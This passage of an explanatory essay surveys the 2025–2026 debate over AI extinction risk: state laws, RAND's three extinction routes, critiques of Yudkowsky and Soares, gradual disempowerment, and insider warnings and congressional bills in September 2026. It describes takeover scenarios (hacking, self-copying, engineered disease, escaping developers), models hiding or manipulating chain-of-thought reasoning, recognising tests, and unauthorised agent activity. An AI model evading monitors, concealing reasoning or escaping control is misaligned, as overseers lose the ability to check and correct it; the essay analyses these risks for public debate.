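| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

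The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and it specifically includes a model that evades its developer's control. Lawmakers kept the advocates' concern but dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

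These laws don't show that legislators believed the extinction warnings. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are also part of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want, and a legislator worried only about cyberattacks could have voted for them. Still, the laws passed despite the backlash. When Republicans in Congress tried to block states from regulating AI in July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, though members had proposed several. Illinois's annual audits will begin two years after those in SB 1047 would have begun if Newsom had not vetoed the bill.

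## 2025 and 2026: can anyone say how extinction would happen?

California's SB 53 counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe. Extinction would mean the deaths of more than eight billion, including people on remote islands and in polar research stations. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic article, points out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Many critics accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think "extinction" is an extreme word for it, and they ask how extinction would happen.

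### Cristianini's request

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, asked how AI could cause extinction in the week the Statement on AI Risk appeared. He wrote, in an essay reprinted in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* (2023), that he knew and respected many of the signatories but that they had offered "no tangible scenario". The Center for AI Safety listed eight kinds of risk on its website, and Cristianini could see how only one, weapons, might kill everybody. The main worry there seemed to be chemical weapons, which are already banned. When US senators twice asked Altman for his worst-case scenario, he said only that the technology could "go quite wrong". Cristianini thought that people who warn of extinction must explain how it could happen, because nobody can act on a vague warning.

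The last point is his weakest. A bank can hire guards without knowing how the next robber will get in, and alignment research or independent testing could help against many routes to extinction at once. But it is fair to ask for an explanation, and advocates have trouble giving one. Critics call the warning empty if advocates describe no route, but every detail they add to a route makes it less probable, as Yudkowsky himself had explained in 2008. They should still be able to describe at least one route that survives examination, even though nobody can reasonably expect them to know in advance how extinction would happen.

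### Checkpoints

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that people would have chances to intervene along any route to extinction. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does not compete with us, they argued, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. Before it could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chipmaking and the upkeep of power stations. Fully automating the economy would take a long time, and people could reconsider at each major step. Until then, a superintelligent system would have reason to keep us alive, much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen.

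This is a strong argument against sudden extinction in the next few years, since a system that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. But that dependence gives the system a reason to wait, and no reason to spare people once it can manage without them. Richards and colleagues also mention in their essay that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. They use this example to show that intelligence does not decide which species survives, but it also shows that living things can cause a mass extinction without competing for anything or meaning any harm.

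Other critics have put the argument more bluntly. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and turn off the computers. By 2023 he too was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument around five checkpoints at which people could prevent extinction: they could decline to build superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and shut it down if it becomes a threat. They thought the last four would probably fail. A superintelligent system could hack, persuade people, copy itself, make money on financial markets, or become so important to banks and power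 grids that nobody would dare to switch it off. This follows if the system far exceeds people at everything, as the definition of superintelligence implies. A system only somewhat better than people might fail at any of these.

They found the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, partly because no leading company joined the pause in 2023. That is weak evidence, since a company that ignores a speculative danger may still respond to an obvious one. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence about recognition, because OpenAI's leaders missed the early warning signs. The company could learn from its mistake because the attack had harmed few people.

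Having several checkpoints offers less protection if the same cause could make people fail at every one. If people had an independent 80% chance of stopping the danger at each of the five, they would fail at all five only 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance that competition between countries leads them to ignore all the warnings, they would fail at all five at least 10% of the time.

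Most advocates agree that people can still prevent extinction, and the pause letter was an attempt to use a checkpoint. The argument would refute the warnings only if people were certain to intervene in time, and they are less likely to intervene if nobody has warned them.

### RAND's three routes

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which comes closest to what Cristianini wanted. Critics had accused RAND of using Open Philanthropy's money to spread the advocates' fears, but the scientist, engineer and mathematician who wrote the study began as sceptics. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

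The researchers hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They then examined how AI might exploit three familiar dangers.

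| Route | What makes it difficult | Could the team rule out extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs | Very nearly: some people would probably survive |
| Pandemic | Communities would isolate themselves | No |
| Climate change | People could move, if necessary to the poles | Yes for ordinary warming, but not for the deliberate release of much more powerful greenhouse gases |

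A pandemic could be catastrophic and still fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%.

The team thought that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI system would need four things to carry one out:

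1. It would need the goal of causing extinction.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would have to keep working after the people who maintained it were gone.

The fourth requirement supports Richards and colleagues, because no AI system can yet do without human labour. The Sociable's report on the study, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), emphasised that AI was currently unlikely to destroy humanity on its own. But Vermeer thought somebody might plausibly build a system that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally, and concluded that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all.

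The hypothesis therefore survived only in a narrow sense. The team found no conclusive threat, but it could not rule out two of the routes. This is a good answer both to people who say that extinction is physically impossible and to people who assume that any large disaster would end in it. The team studied dangers that people already understand, so it could not determine what a superintelligent system might invent.

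The first requirement, that the AI system have extinction as a goal, is too strict. Most advocates expect extinction to be a side effect of something else, as it was with the Devonian plants. How hard it is to reach isolated communities also depends on how much time the system has. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, a contributor pointed out that a system that had already taken control would not need to act quickly. That is true, though a system with no opponents left might also have no reason to go after a few thousand people on an island.

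Vermeer does not want to stop AI development, because people value its benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching more carefully for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. All four would be useful even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, gave a different answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that people can know a superintelligent system would win without knowing how. An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be confident of losing but cannot say which moves will beat him, because he would have to be as good as the program to predict them.

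People can predict an outcome without predicting how it comes about, as chess ratings show. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 800 points gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 99%, and the calculation doesn't involve openings or tactics. But the ratings are based on thousands of earlier games, and there is no comparable record of humans competing against a superintelligence.

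Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start with the power stations, the factories, the armies and the off switches. Skill can make up for only some disadvantages. A strong program can give an amateur its queen and still win, but no player can give checkmate with only a king. The prediction therefore depends on how much people have handed over to AI before the conflict begins, which is what the checkpoints are about.

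The rules of chess are also fixed and known to both players. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real world is worse for us, because a cleverer opponent can use possibilities we have never heard of. They compare us to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what the guns on the Spanish ships would do. But a world without fixed rules can also frustrate the cleverer side, because its experiments may be slow, its information may be wrong, and its opponents can invent new moves too.

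The Aztec comparison supports less than the book claims. The Spanish won with the help of many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic they had not planned, which fits RAND's third requirement, that a takeover needs human help. The Aztecs lost their empire and a very large share of their people, but more than a million people in Mexico still speak their language, so the comparison doesn't show that the winner would kill everybody. The chess comparison doesn't show this either, because checkmate often comes while many of the loser's pieces are still on the board.

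For that, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about the winner's goals. They think that a system pursuing almost any goal with enormous power would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and that the best arrangement would hardly ever include people. This is the old claim that the machine would have other uses for our atoms. It is plausible for a system whose only goal is to get as much as possible of one thing, but less convincing for a system with a mixture of goals, some picked up from human writing, that could keep people alive using very few of its resources.

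### Marcus's review

In 2025 Marcus posted a note, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, advising readers "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He also reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement* that year, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the review at length in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agreed that superintelligence might come fairly soon, that nobody knows how to align it, that governments should be more concerned, and that AI's short-term benefits may not be worth the long-term risks. But he rejected what he saw as the book's other two premises, that any AI smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them and that nothing could then stop it.

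On the first of these, Marcus pointed out that existing AI systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that the book does not predict any, and that indifference is enough. On the second, Marcus thought a machine might win a war against humanity, but that its victory was not certain. He quoted the Prussian field marshal Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and expected people to unite and fight back if attacked.

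Military history gives Marcus some support. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and still lost. But it was trying to save a government while limiting its own losses, which is much harder than destroying things, so the example does not show that people would beat an opponent who cared nothing for their lives. Mowshowitz replied that a large chance of the machine winning would be reason enough not to build it. That is a good argument about policy, but in making it he gives up the certainty in the book's title. Mowshowitz, who admires the book, agrees that its authors are overconfident.

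Marcus also objected to the long story in the middle of the book, in which an AI system escapes from its makers and gradually takes over with the help of an engineered disease. He said the story combines unlikely events, each of which makes the whole less likely. Mowshowitz answered that the system in the story tries several plans at once and expects some to fail, so its success does not depend on every step working.

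Who is right depends on what happens after a failure. Marcus pictures a machine that people catch, while Mowshowitz pictures one that they don't catch or can't stop. Suppose each attempt to take over has only a 5% chance of success. If the system can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But if each failure gives people a 50% chance of shutting the system down for good, the chance that it ever succeeds falls to less than 10%.

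Other reviewers complained about the gaps. Collier's *More Was Possible* said the authors had not fully explained some of their premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said their extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence, but they had offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

In September 2026 Marcus returned to the subject and called the book the best attempt he had seen, but he found its account of the actual killing weak and unconvincing. He had never seen an advocate explain with any sophistication how a motive and superintelligence would lead to "complete annihilation", and he thought the advocates knew nothing about how wars work. The journalist Josh Marshall agreed in Talking Points Memo (*More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*) that most people inside AI companies who warn of extinction know very little about the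 fields it would supposedly come from.

That is a good reason not to rely on an AI engineer's opinion about epidemics. But RAND has long studied nuclear war and other threats to national security, and its team had already found that two routes were very difficult but not impossible. Marcus's complaint is fair when applied to the book's story, which shows how a takeover might happen but not that one is likely, though critics can no longer fairly say that nobody has examined the question seriously.

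### Human failings and gradual loss of control

Some critics think the real danger comes from people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. These critics say that AI can threaten humanity only if people are reckless, greedy or short-sighted, and that there are already good reasons to guard against those failings. If so, hardly anyone needs to study how a machine might take over.

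Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better. But several teams could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their work. If a critic counts that as a failing too, perhaps a failure to coordinate, then every accident with any technology counts as human failing and the argument becomes trivial. Learning which failings matter most also requires studying the disasters they might lead to, just as airlines reduce pilot error by studying crashes in detail. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, especially if they get only one chance with superintelligence.

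One of the critics they cite, RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux, expected a slow-moving disaster in which the existing harms of AI gradually get worse. Some advocates think a slow disaster could end with humans permanently losing control. In the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others described how this might happen without any attack. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Eventually people may have too little money or influence to reverse this, even if every AI system has done exactly what its owner asked.

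Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of their governments can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to collect taxes from them. But Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one and saves much of the oil money for its people. Gradual loss of control is therefore a real possibility that good institutions might prevent. It would also give people more time to respond than a sudden takeover would. They would have many chances to intervene, but perhaps no single moment would look urgent, and the people with the most power to act might be those who were profiting.

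It is less clear that this route ends in extinction. Between about 1915 and 1960, tractors, lorries and cars reduced the number of horses and mules in the United States from about 26 million to about 3 million, although nobody had set out to get rid of them. Horses survived because people like them. Humans who were no longer useful would likewise depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge, or on what machines had learned to value. Machines without goodwill might take the land and energy that people need, or make the planet uninhabitable with their industry. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" says that people could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly or slowly, and thinks this could be more likely than not. But he treats the loss of power and extinction as one outcome,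 and extinction needs a separate argument.

### "Extinction" or "loss of control"?

The philosopher Leonard Dung, who wrote *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, granted in an online comment that he could have defined "disempowerment" more clearly. He added that anyone who expects AI systems to compromise with people should think a milder loss of power much more likely than perpetual oppression or extinction. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. That usage would make the debate harder to follow, because it would leave no common name for a future in which people survive but never regain control.

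| Wording | How well the arguments support it |
|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Very well, but this includes disasters from which people would recover |
| People could permanently lose control of AI | Well, as a possibility, and by both fast and slow routes |
| AI could cause human extinction | Fairly well, as a possibility, though it also needs a way to reach the last survivors and a reason to do so |
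| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | Poorly, because nobody has shown that a machine would certainly win or that it would then leave no survivors |

The arguments justified the phrase "risk of extinction" in the Statement on AI Risk, since a risk is only a possibility. Whether reducing that risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war also depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues rejected that ranking because they thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. "Permanent loss of human control, possibly ending in extinction" would describe the argument more accurately, though less memorably. Critics are right to distinguish loss of control from extinction, but the distinction matters less for policy than they sometimes suggest. Few people, for example, worry less about nuclear war because RAND's team concluded that it would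 probably leave survivors.

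## 2026: warnings from inside the companies and the response in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The post was not carefully worded, but it reached more people than any other warning that year. Within a week a senior colleague had publicly agreed with him, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown, and dozens of members of Congress had called for action.

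### 3 to 12 September

OpenAI had already given people reason to worry when it announced GPT-6 Astra at a press conference on 3 September. Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026) report in *Ten days that changed the course of AI* that the company admitted it was becoming less able to control or monitor its models, and that moments later its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Despite the admission, OpenAI released Astra immediately.

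Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the difficulty in an essay. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that developers grow an AI system more than they design it. They repeat a simple training step an enormous number of times, then study the result rather as neuroscientists study a brain. He described two ways of giving such a system good values, each with a weakness:

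1. Developers can reward good behaviour during training. This usually works, but the model has to apply the lesson to situations that its training did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that went against the spirit of their training.
2. Developers can build on good examples in the text that the model first learns from. But if they then train it to achieve very hard goals, it may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts towards whatever achieves them.

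Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI has to check how its models turn out, mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad plan. Pachocki wrote that this check was becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can work out more without writing anything down.

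Pachocki concluded that no company had solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards. He did not mention extinction. He thought the strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

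Part of his remedy was to build an automated AI researcher that would help with alignment. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of brakes must not scare us"), a 2026 commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu, objected that this would use a system nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding such systems. The objection is most serious where people cannot check the answers. A computer can check a mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a model has good values.

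OpenAI itself was not slowing down. On the day of the essay, the company reported 3.1 days of work by agents for every day of work by a person, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. But according to Fortune (2026), when agents succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once.

Two days later, Coxon published posts accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

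Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Newport quotes the reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, and that senior staff tended to be more concerned than junior staff.

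Neither Coxon, Hubinger nor Marks gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, though anyone who combined their posts would get that figure. Coxon described what AI developers thought could happen by then, Hubinger gave odds for a longer period, and Marks included disasters that people might survive. If the risk were the same each year for ten years, Hubinger's 10% would be about 1 in 95 a year, some 200 times the risk implied by the superforecasters' 2022 estimate.

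On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm of agents behind the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a three-part plan to slow the industry down and committed Anthropic to the first part without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman called for a slowdown the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so as well.

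### Could the companies slow down together?

Their staff had asked for something similar in July, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

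Whether the companies are in that position depends on how much danger they see. Suppose two companies would each get 5 points if both raced or both slowed down, but if only one raced, it would get 8 and its rival would get 1. Suppose also that each company that races endangers both. In one column of the table, this danger lowers both companies' scores by 2 points for each company that races, and in the other by 3.5.

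| What the company and its rival do | Its result if the danger costs 2 | Its result if the danger costs 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5 | 5 |
| It races and the rival slows down | 6 | 4.5 |
| It slows down and the rival races | −1 | −2.5 |
| Both race | 1 | −2 |

With the smaller danger, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 5. With the greater danger, each company prefers to slow down as long as its rival does. It then needs no threat of punishment to keep an agreement, only a way to check that its rival is keeping it too. Chief executives who believe their own warnings should be in the second position, which makes it less surprising that they race while calling for a slowdown.

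The calls did not visibly slow the release of new models. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. But Amodei wanted to slow the development of the next generation of models, and releases are only a rough guide to how fast a company is developing them.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, though Coxon said little that better-known people had not said before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about 1 million views in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the three and thinks the main difference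 was timing.

Americans had turned against data centres that spring. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not good, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, and data centres were less welcome than nuclear power stations. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Many people who already disliked the industry were receptive to more serious warnings about it.

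The Hugging Face attack also gave people a real example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. But the July petition came after both the attack and the turn against data centres, and it had nothing like the same effect. Hubinger's reply was one new element in September. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it made Coxon's warning far more explosive, because a man whose job was to make AI safe had agreed with it and put a number on the risk. AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but most other people heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say that one in ten of the next planes might crash.

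Luck may also explain part of the difference. Lichtenberg describes an information cascade, in which people copy what others appear to believe. Suppose each person privately judges whether a warning is true and is right 60% of the time, and people then announce their opinions one by one. If the first two agree, a third person who privately disagrees should still side with them, because two judgements outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million endorsements carry no more information than the first two. The first two are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so a cascade that begins this way is wrong in 16 cases out of 52, or 31%. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore hardly any evidence that he was right, though it is no evidence that he was wrong, because true warnings can spread this way too.

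### "Receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots"

Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for *Fortune*, complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no law to pass, and had published no emails to show that his employers had ignored a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

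Coxon was more specific in interviews, naming attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" in WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models. He told Fox News that countries had no choice but to cooperate.

Forlini's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. That fear is reasonable, but much milder than his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly. The best evidence that autumn came from other people. Pachocki had described how OpenAI's main check was failing, and on 16 September OpenAI and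 Anthropic disclosed six more cases of unauthorised activity by their models, after reporters had found signs of them.

Many people suspected that Hubinger's post was meant to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before it planned to sell shares at a company valuation of up to $2 trillion. Coxon had an unusually good answer to that charge, because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares in it would have become his to keep. He did still own part of OpenAI. The conservative website The Daily Wire complained that news reports had left out how short his time at Anthropic was. That is a fair point about his knowledge of Anthropic, though he had spent longer inside OpenAI.

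Critics repeated other familiar charges that month. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and salvation are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Marcus, who had rejected Coxon's timeline, called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. If people joined the boycott, the warnings would lose the companies customers, which would count against the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch.

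### Who counts as an expert?

The BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton the day after Coxon's post. When he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks journalists and politicians have learned to respond this way because they lack the means to question scientists, and that Silicon Valley has taken advantage of this. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed" in the coverage. Reporters assumed that the people who make the technology knew best, whether they promised wonders or predicted disaster.

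Bender's point fits the complaint by Marcus and Josh Marshall that people who warn of extinction know little about the fields it would come from. An AI company's staff are also a skewed sample, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to want to work there.

On some questions, though, insiders are the best available witnesses. Pachocki knows better than any linguist whether OpenAI can still follow its models' reasoning. Coxon said that models recognising when they are being tested was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Joe Benton, an Anthropic researcher who called Coxon's account broadly accurate and then left the company, told Reuters that people had no way to oversee AI systems at the scale at which Anthropic was training them. Outsiders may reasonably doubt these insiders' forecasts, but they need other evidence to doubt what they report about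 current systems.

Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, accepted much of what the insiders reported but disagreed about what it implied. He argued that the danger comes from a narrow type of system. The agents behind the summer's attacks had hacking tools, models with their safeguards removed, few limits on what they could do, and days to work without supervision. Ordinary coding agents lack most of these features, and OpenAI had found no serious incident in tens of millions of records of their work. Newport therefore wanted the companies to stop developing the dangerous type, and thought they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

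Newport's criticism is one of the most useful from that month, because a company could act on it at once. OpenAI found that its normal settings made such attacks far rarer, which supports his point. But customers want agents that keep working for hours without help, so companies would give up more by acting on it than Newport thinks. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards to find out what its models could do, and a criminal might remove them to do harm.

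Newport thinks the abilities of agents built on language models are too uneven for them to become superintelligent by themselves. Pachocki agrees that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence and does not match it in every respect, but he thinks a system could become very dangerous if it surpassed people in enough of the abilities that matter.

### The president and the Pentagon

President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). He also wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called the alarm a "hoax" and said any slowdown would benefit only China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as fear of data centres and change, dressed up in well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) adds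 that he expected competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government to deal with the risks.

Michael was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. The dispute does not make Michael wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale does not make Hubinger wrong. But Michael did not explain how competition would help with a danger that Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei all blamed partly on competition.

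Trump's point about China is more serious, although it concerns the remedy rather than the danger. The Huxiu commentator made the same argument from the Chinese side, saying that a country that is behind will never catch up if it agrees to slow down. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve an American monopoly. A slowdown that applied equally to both countries could hardly benefit only China and also keep it behind permanently. Each side was picturing a slowdown that bound only its own country, which is a good reason to want an agreement that both can verify.

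### What Congress did

Dozens of members called for urgent action in the first three days, most of them Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes some of what they proposed:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill with a Republican co-sponsor that would require AI developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could operate.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
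- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, suggested a special committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session.

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, called the risk "scary as hell". He was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they thought the matter was urgent. The House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

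Some Democrats were not persuaded either. The senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This member still supported a special committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff from learning about AI.

Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. The list included no one from an AI company and no critic of the extinction warnings.

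That list reflects years of campaigning, which had given the advocates well-known speakers and ready-made proposals by the time senators suddenly wanted to know about the danger. Cotra had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tegmark's institute had called for a ban on superintelligence the year before. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described an effort to convince the general public, which included a popular video of Sanders with Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of the research group Palisade. The trailer for a documentary on the subject had 5.8 million views.

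The conservative writer Dmitri Bolt (2026), in *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*, accused *Time* of putting the alarm on its cover without telling readers about the funding behind it. The funding is a good reason for disclosure, but it does not explain the timing of Congress's response. Advocates had been spending money in Washington since at least 2023, and Sharma's resignation in February 2026 did not produce a rush of bills. The advocates' campaign prepared some members of Congress to respond, while the summer's incidents and Hubinger's reply gave many others a reason to listen.

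### Three proposals, none of them law

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of new models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows the main differences.

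| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

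These proposals go well beyond the state laws, which rely mainly on disclosure and, in Illinois, on audits. The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Pachocki and Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times by then, and the rules would first apply to models with horizons 32 times as long as those the drafters knew. If Amodei's forecast about the internet is right, the danger would also arrive before the measures took effect, since his 12 months end in September 2027.

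### Voters, a lawsuit and Christiano

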